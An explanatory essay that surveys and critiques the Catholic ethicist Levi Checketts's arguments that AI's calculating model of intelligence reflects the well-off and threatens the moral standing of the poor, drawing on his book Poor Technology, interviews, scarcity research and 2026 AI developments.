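# Levi Checketts on AI's future and the interests of the poor

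## Who is Levi Checketts, and what has he written about AI's future?

Levi Checketts is an American Catholic ethicist who teaches religion and philosophy at Hong Kong Baptist University and writes about artificial intelligence and poverty. He argues that the people promoting human-level AI are comfortable technologists who have mistaken their own way of thinking for intelligence in general. If society accepts their definition of intelligence, he argues, it will find it easier to disregard the poor. He thinks grand hopes and fears about AI add to the harm by distracting people from their existing obligations to their neighbours. He makes this case in his book *Poor Technology* (2024).

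### A childhood offered as evidence

Checketts called the book "very much autobiographical" in *The Story of Levi Checketts*, a 2024 interview for AI and Faith, an organisation that brings religious thinkers into debates about AI. His family never starved, he said, but it never had money for doctors' visits, new clothes or fresh food. He went to college on full financial aid and was shocked that his classmates took spending money for granted. He grew up in a Latter-day Saint household and converted to Catholicism as a student, partly because of its attention to the person in society.

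Checketts's conversion left him wondering why many poor Americans support things that seem to go against their own interests. In his last year of college, he took a class on the Catholic Worker movement, which Dorothy Day and Peter Maurin founded to live and work alongside the poor. It was clear to people like Day and Maurin that poor workers gain from unions, welfare programmes and regulation, but his own family tended to oppose all of these. He took his question to graduate school, then put it aside because he could not see how to address it and because Catholic theology, as he puts it, tends to talk about the poor rather than with them.

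He turned to the ethics of technology instead. Hong Kong Baptist University lists degrees from Notre Dame and Boston College and a doctorate from the Graduate Theological Union in Berkeley, California, awarded in January 2018 for a dissertation called *Homo gubernator: A Moral Anthropology for New Technologies*. While finishing it, he taught business ethics at two schools, one with many lower-income students and one with higher-income students. He did not name the schools in the interview, but the university lists three San Francisco Bay Area colleges where he taught: Holy Names, St Mary's and Santa Clara. The contrast between the two groups of students, and some business models' dependence on technology, showed him how the older question about the interests of the poor connected to the newer one about AI. A friend, Sophia Park, also pressed him to write in a clearer voice of his own. Reflecting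 on her advice, he concluded that education trains people out of thinking the way the poor often do.

Checketts is fairly careful about how much his childhood can prove. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Marginalization of the Poor*, Checketts (2022) says that he knew "first-world poverty", with its lack of resources and stunted opportunities, and adds in a footnote that his family owned its houses for most of his childhood. He never experienced the ways in which race, gender, disability and addiction can make poverty worse. The poverty of a disabled peasant widow in El Salvador, he writes, differs from that of a child working in a factory in Nepal, and both differ from that of a low-income Black family in the United States. He calls his working definition of poverty (scarce and insecure resources, marginalisation, domination) a "nearly meaningless generalization". His testimony is good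 evidence that some poor people reason in ways that better-off observers misread, but it cannot establish how poor people in general think. For that he relies on sociology and liberation theology.

He is an assistant professor in Hong Kong and associate director of his university's Centre for Applied Ethics, and he co-edits *Techné*, a journal of the philosophy of technology. He also advises the Catholic Church on AI. He leads the Asian AI Research Group for the Vatican's Dicastery for Culture and Education, according to U.S. Catholic, a magazine he has written for. According to his profile at AI and Faith, where he has been a contributing fellow since August 2021, he also takes part in a committee on AI run jointly by the Vatican's Pontifical Council for Culture and Santa Clara University.

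### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work humans can do. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all of that work. The *AI Catholic Primer* (Pauline Media Studies, 2026) distinguishes the two in much the same way, as human-level ability across domains and ability beyond that of humans in nearly every respect.

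Checketts means something more demanding by AGI. In 2022 he described general AI as the popular picture of a computer that is conscious and thinks as people do, or at least can act that way. In the AI and Faith interview he called AGI "something like consciousness or understanding" and said that the discussion of it is ultimately about treating AI as persons. One reason he doubts that anyone will achieve AGI is that he thinks care, wonder and wisdom cannot be quantified. A system could do every kind of office work and still not be AGI in his sense, so his doubt is only partly a prediction about what machines will be able to do.

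An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects, so a disaster can count even if people survive it. In *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, an interview with the philosopher David Thorstad, the hosts of the podcast Bio(un)ethical likewise include threats that would "drastically curtail" humanity's future.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. People often treat the two as the same, partly because they share a history. According to the *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, effective altruism began in the mid-2000s with GiveWell and Giving What We Can, two organisations focused on helping people alive now. Alice Crary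 (2023), a fierce critic, gives a compatible account in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*: the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded a programme aimed at poverty in the global South and at animals in factory farms, and longtermism grew out of it later. Effective altruists who pay for help to poor people now therefore have an obvious answer to the complaint that clever people neglect today's poor, while longtermists need a different one.

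The preferential option for the poor is the Catholic teaching that the needs and experience of the poor come first in moral judgment. Many Catholics take this to be mainly about arranging the economy to raise up the poor. Checketts takes it further, following liberation theology, which began in Latin America and interprets Christian faith from the situation of the poor and oppressed. Near the end of the 2022 article, he calls for a preferential option *of* the poor, meaning that Christians should prize the perspectives of poor people above "bourgeois" ones, those of people who own capital or share the outlook of those who do. He uses the teaching to ask whether AI will make some people richer and others poorer, and whether it will help people whom nobody listens to speak for themselves. He concentrates on the second question, which is less familiar in writing about AI.

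### The writings in order

Checketts criticized technologists' view of the human being before he began to analyze class. Around 2018 he gave a talk for the Center for Theology and the Natural Sciences on mind uploading, the hope that a person could escape death by copying the patterns of their brain into a computer. He objected to the view behind that hope, sometimes called "patternism", that a person simply is a pattern of brain activity. He also worried that its backers might impose this view by building the technology, without ever having to win the argument. The talk's abstract names the AI pioneers Alan Turing and Marvin Minsky and refers to "transhumanist entrepreneurs", people who want to use technology to pass beyond human biological limits, but it does not mention the poor.

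Checketts brings the two together in his 2022 article, a 25-page peer-reviewed paper in a special issue of the *Journal of Moral Theology*. He writes in the abstract that AI programmers "tend to see intelligence as what they have", which he identifies with the outlook of wealthy, able-bodied, white men. The article is about general AI as a model of human intelligence and doesn't forecast when such AI might arrive. He worries about a future in which companies, governments and famous admirers of AI persuade everyone else to accept a narrow meaning of "intelligent". He discusses systems more capable than people in only one sentence, where he says that even an AI intended to surpass human thinking has a structure that humans can make sense of, and so still rests on somebody's model of human thought.

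The same issue carried *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Theology* (Green, Gaudet and colleagues, 2022), a discussion among eleven scholars, including Checketts and the theologian Noreen Herzfeld. Checketts repeatedly cites Herzfeld's work on AI as something people make in their own image.

Fortress Press then published *Poor Technology* in January 2024. Checketts explained in Living Lutheran's *AI and the image of God* that the book grew out of a talk at Union Theological Seminary in New York. In the talk, he argued that people often break the two great commandments, to love God and to love one's neighbour, when they talk about AI. Some Silicon Valley engineers were calling AI "the new god", and one had started a church, Way of the Future, to worship it. He reasoned that if people hold up AI as the image of God, anyone whose thinking does not resemble an algorithm looks less than human.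 At first he was thinking especially of neurodivergent people, and the book extends the point to the poor.

The book challenges the promise that AI will bring general improvement. AI and Faith's review, *How do we help a broken world?*, quotes a list from the book's opening pages in which AI will transform industry, leisure, government and health and "make us all rich". In the fifth chapter, Checketts also works through what it would take to build an AI around the perspective of the poor, with poor people involved at every stage from funding to training. He told Living Lutheran, however, that he remains sceptical that this is possible.

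He gave both interviews after the book came out, and they are the most convenient guide to his views on the larger forecasts. In the AI and Faith interview, he says directly whether he expects AGI and what he would like AI to do instead. In the interview for Living Lutheran, the magazine of the Evangelical Lutheran Church in America, he says more about the church's role and about forecasts of wonder and disaster. He also co-edited a scholarly volume that Springer published in 2025, but it is weaker evidence of his own position because editors also include other people's arguments.

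Checketts's most recent article is a newspaper piece on *Magnifica Humanitas*, the encyclical on AI that Pope Leo XIV released in May 2026. An encyclical is a formal letter meant to guide moral, social and theological thought (Shafiabady, von Guttner Sporzynski and Cornish, *Pope Leo warns of AI's risks to humanity in his first encyclical*). A month after its release, in *Magnifica Humanitas on education, the economy and labour*, Checketts (2026) told readers of the *Sunday Examiner*, Hong Kong's English-language Catholic weekly, what the letter meant for the city's schools, finance and jobs. The article doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It is about the next few years in Hong Kong, including students who let chatbots do their reading, whereas the talk eight years earlier was about mind uploading. He also discussed the encyclical at length on a podcast, Philosophy for All's *Deep Dive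 into Pope Leo XIV's Magnifica Humanitas*.

### Which futures he names

Longtermism, effective altruism and existential risk do not come up in either of the 2024 interviews or in the 2026 article. In the 2022 article, Checketts makes his case without using any of the three terms before the conclusion.

Checketts refers to AGI constantly. The word "superintelligence" appears once in the AI and Faith interview, in quotation marks, as something that AI optimists promise. In the 2022 article, he singles out the inventor Ray Kurzweil as a leading theorist of AGI, and lists Kurzweil, Elon Musk and the late Stephen Hawking as celebrities whose followers help to fix the public meaning of intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than almost anyone to make existential risk from AI a subject of study, but Checketts mentions him only in a footnote, alongside Hubert Dreyfus, John Searle and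 Mark Coeckelbergh, as a writer interested in AI that thinks, or seems to think, as humans do. The machines that turn on humanity in the article come from films and novels, including Skynet in the *Terminator* series, and Checketts reads them as fantasies about what it is to be human.

The one explicit link to effective altruism comes from Timothy Clancy, a Jesuit philosopher at Gonzaga University, not from Checketts himself. In an endorsement for *Poor Technology*, Clancy praises the book as a timely critique of the "millennial mirage" of effective altruism and says that it takes on AI's "doomsayers" as well as its enthusiasts. This is some evidence that a sympathetic reader saw the movement as one of the book's targets, but Clancy gives no argument and does not mention longtermism.

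Other critics have been more direct. In a September 2025 position paper, AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies the social effects of automated systems, complained that AGI and superintelligence receive outsized attention while existing models already need urgent governance. It discussed longtermism and effective altruism by name. Checketts came closest to this when he told Living Lutheran that he hoped Christians would not take at face value "the most fabulous promises, or threats, made by AI prognosticators". He did not say whom he meant, and the phrase could describe longtermists who warn of extinction or company founders with products to sell.

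## Why does he say that AI's idea of intelligence leaves out the poor?

Checketts does not number his steps, but the argument comes down to four, and they need different kinds of support.

1. AI researchers model intelligence as calculation. This is a historical claim about a field.
2. That model reflects the people who built it. This is historical too, with a claim about motives attached.
3. Poverty teaches people other ways of reasoning. This is an empirical claim, and economists and psychologists have tested parts of it.
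4. If a society ties moral worth to intelligence, and defines intelligence as AI researchers do, the poor lose standing. This is a moral argument that also contains a prediction about how people will behave.

### Intelligence as calculation

In the 2022 article, Checketts traces the calculating model through Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Ray Kurzweil. In 1950, Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a judge, conversing by text, can tell a machine from a person. Wiener founded cybernetics, which describes both animals and machines as systems that steer themselves by feedback. Kurzweil expects engineers to reproduce the mind by copying the patterns of the brain. All three treated thinking as something a machine could in principle do, an assumption Checketts objects to.

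The first chapter of *Poor Technology* starts earlier, with the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz and the engineer Claude Shannon. As AI and Faith's review reconstructs it, the reasoning is that a machine can hold information, all information reduces to patterns of binary digits, and one digital computer can imitate any other. If human beings are also machines, then a computer could have a human mind. The conclusion depends mostly on that last premise. The history is fairly standard, and e-flux's *abnormal encephalization in the age of machine learning* traces much the same line from Leibniz through Charles Babbage to Turing.

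Turing doesn't fit well as the founder of the view that intelligence *is* calculation, though. Against the Current (2026) points out that he said "machine" and "intelligence" both needed definitions but never gave any. His test assesses only behaviour, and a judge could ask about hunger or rent as easily as about chess. Checketts has a better case about later researchers, who he says settled on intelligence rather than consciousness because they could quantify intelligence, as an IQ test does.

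He also draws on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that much human skill depends on having a body and knowing one's way around a situation, and that nobody could write it all down as rules. This was a strong objection to the hand-written programs of Dreyfus's day, but it is harder to apply to language models, which learn from examples. These models still run on arithmetic, but so do weather simulations, and using arithmetic to model something doesn't imply a belief that the thing itself is arithmetic. "Calculation" can mean the way a machine works or a standard of good reasoning, and Checketts sometimes switches between them without saying so. His argument depends on the second meaning, which he supplies when he writes that AI is meant to make "ideal choices", free of social pressure, and always to pick the option with the best predicted outcome. He says such a system would never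 take out a payday loan, fall for a pyramid scheme or buy unhealthy food.

### Whose intelligence?

Herzfeld holds that people make AI in their own image, and Checketts asks which people. The founding group was small. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, notes that John McCarthy coined the term in a grant proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth, which he wrote with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Shannon. Checketts gives better evidence in his second chapter, where he writes that "computer" was once a job title, held mostly by women, and that people came to associate computing with intelligence only after it became men's work. If that history is right, the prestige of computing followed the status of the people doing it.

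In the third chapter, Checketts adds a Marxist account of interests. Wages are part of the cost of making a product, so owners gain when machines replace workers. Developers and their employers therefore have a reason to see human work as a set of measurable tasks, because machines can take over those tasks. Checketts calls AGI "a fetish of fetishes". A fetish, in Marx's sense, is something people treat as valuable in itself, though its value comes from relations between people. He complains that praise for AI's profits pushes aside matters such as displaced factory workers, the people used up in preparing training data, and charitable money that goes to "AI safety" instead of poverty relief.

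Checketts offers one case from inside the industry. Timnit Gebru, a Black researcher at Google, tried to publish a paper on the environmental impact and biases of large language models. Google asked her to withdraw it or remove its employees' names. She asked for an explanation, and by Checketts's account Google fired her and later her colleague Margaret Mitchell. (Google maintained that Gebru had resigned.) The episode shows who could overrule whom at Google, which gives some support to his view that marginal perspectives carry little weight there. It offers little evidence of how the company's engineers understood intelligence.

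An interest in automation explains why people fund AI, but a theory can serve its authors' interests and still be true. Turing's life also complicates the class argument. He came from a comfortable family, but he was gay, and after a British court convicted him for it in 1952, he accepted hormone treatment to avoid prison. Today's models also learn from text by enormous numbers of people, many of them poor. Checketts told Living Lutheran, however, that AI training is modeled on the register that schools teach, with "proper diction" and certain assumptions about logic and the order of a story. That is plausible, since developers do reward models for sounding educated. But he goes further and says that AI is "inherently" anti-poor in the way it communicates, and he gives no comparisons of how models treat people who write differently, which he would need to support that claim.

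### Taste, scarcity and survival

Checketts takes his account of taste from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that people use taste to distinguish themselves from other classes. Bourdieu saw tastes as first of all distastes. In his account, the upper classes define refinement by rejecting what workers like, so working-class taste serves mainly as a contrast. Checketts gives the example of Nickelback, a rock band with many hits and a reputation as one of the most hated groups in music.

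He adds that poor people's tastes are not fully their own either. Wealthier people produce much of the culture sold to the poor. Jeff Foxworthy, for example, who became famous for jokes about being a "redneck", was the son of an IBM executive. Income, leisure time and access to shops also shape what people like. Checketts concedes that poor people often buy instant food and poor-quality goods, and that they spend more of their spare money on pleasure than on investment. He thinks these choices look irrational only to someone who ignores the conditions behind them.

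The main condition is scarcity, which ranges from having nothing to fall back on when something goes wrong to not knowing where the next meal will come from. Checketts says that people in this position choose in "survival" mode, while AI researchers assume "ideal choice" mode. He told AI and Faith that poor people tend to care more about immediate survival than about long-term payoffs, and so reach different conclusions about what an intelligent decision is.

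Suppose a household can have $200 today or $300 in twelve weeks. Waiting earns 50 per cent, far more than any savings account pays. But the household owes $200 in rent on Friday and has no savings. If it misses the payment, it owes a $60 late fee and faces a 10 per cent risk of an eviction that would cost $2,000, for an expected loss of $260. If it borrows the rent from a payday lender charging $15 per $100 every two weeks, the fees over twelve weeks come to $180. Either amount is more than the $100 the household would gain by waiting.

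| Choice | Money received | Rent | Other expected costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the cash now | $200 | $200 | $0 | $0 |
| Wait, and borrow the rent | $300 | $200 | $180 | –$80 |
| Wait, and miss the rent | $300 | $200 | $260 | –$160 |
| Wait, and pay the rent from savings | $300 | $200 | $0 | +$100 |

Only a household with savings can choose the last row. For households without savings, taking the smaller sum is the best decision available, and an observer who calls it impatience has not accounted for their rent.

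The example supports Checketts's defence of the poor, but it fits poorly with his contrast between survival and calculation. Choosing the cash is also the right answer by ordinary arithmetic if the right numbers are included, and an AI system that knew about the rent could give the same advice. Well-off people may be leaving something out of the calculation, and the poor household may be reasoning much as anyone else would in its place.

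Research on scarcity tends to support this more modest reading. The best-known study is *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function* (2013), by Anandi Mani, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues. They asked shoppers at a New Jersey mall to think about an expensive car repair and then gave them reasoning tests. Poorer shoppers did worse after imagining a bill of $1,500 than one of $150, while for richer shoppers the size of the bill made little difference. Indian sugarcane farmers also scored lower before the harvest, when money was short, than after it. The researchers concluded that money worries use up mental capacity. That would explain some bad decisions without blaming anyone's character, but it also describes poverty as an impairment, whereas Checketts wants to describe it as a source of insight.

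Later evidence is mixed. Michael O'Donnell and colleagues (2021) reran twenty studies from the literature on the psychology of scarcity. Some effects replicated strongly and others clearly did not, so it is unwise to rely on any single experiment here. In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, Leandro Carvalho, Stephan Meier and Stephanie Wang (2016) randomly assigned low-income Americans to be surveyed shortly before or shortly after payday. Those surveyed before payday were more eager to have money sooner, but they were no more impatient about when to do a piece of work, and they did no worse on cognitive tests. This fits the household in the table quite well, because being short of cash made people want cash but otherwise left their reasoning much the same.

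Checketts claims that the poor differ in more than preferring money sooner. He cites research from Berkeley which found that people of lower social status were more generous, trusting and helpful. He attributes both this and higher rates of property crime to the need to survive, which people can meet by cooperating or by taking, but he says the generosity comes from empathy and not from self-interest. This would be his best evidence that the poor have a distinct way of thinking if it were solid, but Angelos Stamos and colleagues (2020) failed to reproduce the Berkeley result in two preregistered replications. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop (2021) delivered misaddressed envelopes to rich and poor households in a Dutch city, and the rich returned more of them. Once the researchers allowed for the financial pressure on the poor households, they found no difference in how much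 either group cared about others. That finding supports the view that the poor are as decent as everyone else, but it undercuts the claim that poverty makes people more virtuous.

A further difficulty is that some poor people hold bourgeois values and would defend them. Checketts knows this from his own family, who opposed unions and welfare. If an AI company did consult the poor, they might tell it that hard work pays and that benefits are for the lazy.

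In a 2022 article, Checketts argues that the upper classes impose their values on the poor through law, the economy and culture. He borrows the idea of "false consciousness", in which people believe they have more economic freedom than they do, from the Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács. Those he calls the "good poor" think of themselves as only temporarily poor and look down on their neighbours. He illustrates this with Bong Joon-ho's film *Parasite*, in which the struggling Kims admire the rich Parks and viciously displace other servants to win their favour.

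This explains how a poor person could come to hold such views, but it does not show that the views are mistaken. It is also hard to reconcile with his wish to prize the perspectives of the poor. If a poor person's opinion counts as authentic only when it differs from what the rich believe, the theorist decides which poor people to listen to. Checketts could avoid the problem by saying that poor people have useful knowledge of their own circumstances whatever their politics. His mother or father could be wrong about unions and still know what it takes to get through a month without money for a doctor. This claim is smaller than his, but I think it is enough to show that a definition of intelligence drawn from the well-off misses something.

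### From intelligence to moral standing

Checketts uses actor-network theory, developed by the sociologists Michel Callon and Bruno Latour, to explain how a technical definition of intelligence could become a social one. In this theory, an invention succeeds when its promoters "enrol" enough others, such as funders, officials, users and even materials. French planners once failed to launch an electric car because they enrolled too few of these. AI's promoters have enrolled the richest companies in the world and the American military. Checketts expects the public to adopt their meaning of "intelligent" and to look down on people who depart from it.

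This matters morally, he argues, because Western ethics already ties dignity to reason. Thomas Aquinas held that human beings bear God's image because they are intelligent and have free will, and Checketts says that virtually every moral theory, including utilitarianism, gives intelligence similar importance. That claim is too broad, because Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, held that whether a being counts morally depends on whether it can suffer. Many people who argue for the moral status of AI or animals follow him. Someone who grants rights on that basis would have no reason to rank a poor person below a clever machine.

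History supports the warning more strongly than moral theory does. Checketts told AI and Faith that in the past century alone societies persecuted, arrested, sterilized and mocked people with "divergent models of thinking". Sterilization was a central tool of eugenics, the movement to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883, and McGowan recounts that eugenicists believed people inherited poverty and criminality along with intelligence. Virginia, for example, committed Carrie Buck, a poor teenager who had become pregnant after a rape, to an institution for the "feeble-minded". In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed the state to sterilize her, although her school records showed normal progress.

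Other writers see the same inheritance in AI. An essay for the Social Science Research Council discusses *Disabling Intelligences*, in which Rua Williams, a computing scholar at Purdue University, argues that eugenic logic lies behind current AI projects. Buck's case shows that officials have used a label of low intelligence to strip poor people of basic rights, but they did so decades before anyone built an AI system, so the case is not evidence that AI makes this more likely to happen again.

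Checketts's prediction is milder than the history might suggest. His main fear is that if AI sets the standard of what is valuable, officials will find it easier to justify policies that isolate and disadvantage the poor. He is less worried that people will treat the poor like old computers. He points out that American authorities pursue welfare fraud harder than wage theft, and that an automated benefits system cannot respond to an appeal as a social worker can. These harms are real, but a benefits system can cause all of them without anyone calling it intelligent. AI could even have the opposite effect. If machines make calculation easy, people may admire it less and value care or courage more.

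In 2022 Checketts thought the poor could be protected either by denying that intelligence confers dignity or by widening the meaning of intelligence to include the drive to survive and an awareness of one's place in society. He preferred to widen it. That would help a shrewd poor person but leave people with severe intellectual disabilities unprotected, a problem he raises in a footnote. In 2024 he told Living Lutheran that the Bible never makes intelligence a precondition for dignity. This position is safer because it protects people however the argument about intelligence turns out.

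### Does the argument need AGI to fail?

Checketts told AI and Faith that he did not think anyone would "really achieve AGI". He argued that wonder and wisdom cannot be quantified, and that differences in language and culture lead people to understand the world differently. He said engineers would at best make something that people treat like an intelligent human until they reflect more deeply. Two years earlier, he had written that no AI had clearly passed the Turing test and that researchers mostly did not train AI to exceed humans.

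Both of the 2022 statements are now out of date. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when the researchers told it to adopt the persona of a shy young person who used slang, and 36 per cent of the time without the persona. The model therefore did better when it sounded less like the ideal reasoner Checketts describes.

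Mathematics is an even clearer case of AI exceeding people. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In December 2026, *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported in "Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?" that Anthropic had posted a paper by its model Claude settling that problem, which had been open for decades. Claude built a counterexample, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the argument. It is now much harder to argue that machines will not match human intellectual work than it was for Checketts in 2024. His point about quantification was never strong evidence for that forecast, since a system can write well about grief without anyone having quantified it.

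The proofs do not affect his doubt about consciousness. They even fit his division of labour, since he listed "mathematical synthesis" among the tasks AI should do for people and considered AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, more important than the defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol.

The moral argument does not depend on the forecast, because the poor can lose standing if enough people accept a narrow definition of intelligence, whether or not any machine ever has a mind. AI's success may make the danger worse, because a machine that solves famous problems adds to the prestige of the definition it meets. As one remedy, Checketts urged Christians in 2022 to speak of AI as "calculating machinery and not intelligence". That was easier to ask before machines began solving problems that had defeated the best mathematicians. A defence of the poor that relies on that description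 will weaken with each new result.

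## What does he say about promises of abundance and warnings of catastrophe?

Checketts also has objections that do not depend on how machines think. He doubts that much of what AI promises would reach the poor, even if it delivered everything on the list that opens *Poor Technology*, from better government and health to riches for everyone. Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2024), a Jesuit institute in Brazil, reported his simplest reply when it announced a lecture by him. He replies that war, hunger and disease persist despite the promises. That is weak by itself, because a promise about the future may still be fulfilled. His other replies, about the will to help and the motives of companies, are harder to answer.

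### Why abundance might not reach the poor

Checketts told AI and Faith that "we have the resources we need to address poverty" but that we lack any real interest in using them. If he is right, the world could get richer under the same owners while the poor stay about as poor as they are now.

This is convincing about food and housing, which rich countries could already pay for, but less so about disease. In the lecture, published in Portuguese as *IA e a experiência da pobreza* (2024), Checketts lists malaria and tuberculosis among the afflictions of the poor, and better drugs would help with both. Cheaper technology also reduces the goodwill required. A health ministry with $1 million can give a $100 treatment to 10,000 people. If research brings the price down to $10, the ministry can treat 100,000 people on the same budget.

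Checketts replies that companies build AI to earn a high return, and that helping the poor rarely earns one because it moves resources from the rich to the poor. In the lecture he also extends his argument about wages beyond rich countries, asking what will happen to call centres in India and the Philippines, and to factories in Vietnam and Bangladesh, once machines cost less than workers.

The profit motive does not fully explain all of his examples, though. He cites the political scientist Virginia Eubanks on Indiana, which automated its welfare system in 2008 to remove corruption and waste. Many people who qualified for benefits lost them because of missing documents, system failures and untrained support staff. Contractors led by IBM ran much of the new system, but the state itself had chosen to automate. Checketts's broader explanation is that Americans treat wealth as a sign of good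 character, so he doubts that the United States wants to develop AI to help the poor.

He also compares AI to the philosopher's stone, which alchemists hoped would turn base metal into gold. He argues that the promised growth is physically impossible because a finite planet cannot support unlimited growth. But AI could make everyone much richer without unlimited growth. He makes a better point about energy when he responds to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who calls AI the only solution to climate change. Checketts answers that AI is making climate change worse now, and that the poor suffer most from it.

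### How much he says about the threats

He says far less about catastrophe. In Living Lutheran, he advises against taking AI forecasters' "promises, or threats" at face value but doesn't discuss any particular threat. His fullest treatment of the subject is the Brazilian lecture. It was part of a series with "human existential risk" in its title, but he spent most of the lecture on resources, the values built into AI and the dignity of the poor.

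Checketts mentions Nick Bostrom's fear that a machine built to make paper clips could destroy the planet. He contrasts this with the problems he thinks serious AI ethicists study, such as bias, blind trust, privacy and environmental damage, which are less dramatic but already affect people. Criticism that shares the exaggerations of a technology's promoters is "criti-hype", a term he borrows from Lee Vinsel, a scholar of science and technology. He says that people worried about cars early on, but cars did not turn cities into concrete jungles within a few decades, so observers should watch what AI is actually changing. This is sensible advice about a slow technology, but the mathematical results of 2026 make the comparison with cars less reassuring than it was in 2024.

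Checketts thinks the fear of AGI rests on ranking moral worth by intelligence. He says that people such as Elon Musk and Sam Altman follow Bostrom in expecting AGI to quickly become far more intelligent, until it stands to humans as humans stand to ants. In his view, this comparison implies that a superintelligence would be better than people, and educated people better than the poor. Some enthusiasts may well think that way, but the paper-clip story depends on the possibility that a machine could be extremely capable and have worthless aims. Someone who fears being treated like an ant is usually worried about power, and can believe that ants and people both deserve better.

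Checketts also criticizes effective altruists by name in the lecture, so the connection does not rest only on Timothy Clancy's endorsement of the book. He accuses them of channelling charity back into technology companies they own. Citing Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru, he sees a colonial mentality in wealthy Westerners who rank AI research above mosquito nets. He finds this ironic because the movement grew from Peter Singer's argument that the rich should give their surplus to people in need. He gives no figures for the movement's spending and names no donor who funds their own company. Longtermism appears only in a translator's note.

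He then says that AI does not really help the poor, and that this, rather than the choice of charity, is the main problem. Whether AI helps the poor is a factual question, and evidence from 2026 bears on it.

### Idols and Christian hope

Checketts's theological objection begins with the engineers who called AI a "new god". His example is Way of the Future, the church founded by Anthony Levandowski, who worked on self-driving cars. Patheos' *The Church of Artificial Intelligence Develops Its Theology* (2017) reported that Levandowski was the church's "Dean", could appoint its board and was writing its scripture, "The Manual".

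Religious language has spread well beyond one engineer's church, which alone would be weak evidence about an industry. Religion News Service's *Building God, Fearing Doom* (2026) describes some people who hope that AI will overcome death and others who foresee the end of civilization, and both groups use religious language. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* treats this as unsurprising, since people have always imagined themselves in relationships with gods and spirits.

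Checketts thinks the danger is that people see a clean and efficient version of themselves in AI. He draws on the Catholic philosopher Jean-Luc Marion's distinction between an icon, which directs the viewer towards a God beyond description, and an idol, which reflects the viewer's own gaze. The Lutheran theologian Philip Hefner called AI a "technomirror", and Checketts compares its admirers to Narcissus, who came to harm by staring at his reflection. AI does not have lice, sleep on benches or ask for welfare. The poor, he says, are more like the double in a horror story, close enough to us to be disturbing. People therefore find it easier to imagine rights for a machine than to respect a homeless person. He recalls that Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a robot made in Hong Kong, while Saudi women lacked basic rights.

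The charge of idolatry fits the hopes better than the fears, since a person who wants to stop a dangerous machine is not worshipping it. A reader who does not believe in God can still accept the point about resemblance. Checketts told AI and Faith that moral concern should eventually extend beyond humans, even to AI, but he worried that most people lack the energy to care about so much and would neglect the marginalized.

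Checketts draws a different picture of a good future from Christian hope. He follows the Jesuits Ignacio Ellacuría and Jon Sobrino, who contrasted a "civilization of wealth", devoted to accumulation, with a "civilization of poverty", which puts human rights and community first. In a passage from his book quoted in AI and Faith's review, he calls automated abundance a utopia from "the impoverished imagination of the industrial upper class". He admits that his own alternative is just as utopian. It comes from God's promises that the last will be first and that every tear will be dried, so a Christian can ask of any promised future whether the last have come first in it. By asking this, Christians can see whether a forecast of plenty has left out something they are supposed to want, though they can't show that a technical forecast is wrong.

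### An AI built with the poor

In the fifth chapter's thought experiment, poor people help build an AI system and bring their own priorities to it from the start, instead of testing a product someone else designed. Checketts hopes that AI might then help them argue for themselves and secure better outcomes.

Checketts doubts the project partly because it still treats poverty as a mathematical problem, when he thinks it is a problem of motivation. An AI system needs measurable goals, and he says in the lecture that measurement turns the people the system serves into numbers. Participation also leaves open who takes part, because he believes the worst off are those whose lives nobody can put into words. He even criticizes liberation theology. Gustavo Gutiérrez, one of its founders, adopted the Brazilian educator Paulo Freire's idea of raising the consciousness of the poor, and Checketts finds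 it paternalistic for educated people to explain to the poor why they are poor.

Cristina Traina, a theologian at Fordham University, raised another difficulty in her 2026 review of the book. Checketts wants poor people to tell their stories and the upper classes to listen until they recognize the limits of their own reasoning. Traina objects that this may just repeat Pope Leo XIII's appeal to capital to treat labour better. She also suggests that Black theology, womanist theology (developed by Black women) and mujerista theology (developed by Latinas) might have made him less pessimistic about whether theology can speak from the perspective of the poor.

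Her objection is strong. If the rich lack the will to help, a remedy that relies on them to listen depends on that same missing will. Building an AI with the poor would depend on it too, unless poor people could raise the money themselves.

His later work offers part of an answer. *Social and Ethical Considerations of AI in East Asia and Beyond* (Checketts and Chan, 2025) collects papers from a 2023 conference in Hong Kong. Its *Introduction* (2025) lists both "ghost workers" and "existential threats" among the book's subjects, so he did not leave out the larger fears. Ghost workers are the people who label and filter data for AI out of public view. In the 2024 lecture, Checketts had drawn on the journalist Karen Hao's reporting about them, including her reporting on Kenyans who suffered psychological harm from reviewing obscene text to make ChatGPT safer. *An Interview with Karen Hao, Technology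 Journalist* (2025), a chapter in the same volume, covers the trauma of such work and gives a hopeful account of what dignified work could be.

By June 2026, dignified work was one of his main themes. In his article on *Magnifica Humanitas*, Checketts reports that jobs open to Hong Kong's university graduates fell from 80,000 in 2022 to 31,000. He blames the automation of entry-level positions but does not consider other causes. He follows Pope Leo XIV in warning that an income without work can still leave people idle and diminished. He also quotes Leo's call for "a vigilant State", for laws that redistribute wealth and for policies that make retraining available to everyone. This call goes further than an appeal to conscience because laws can bind unwilling employers.

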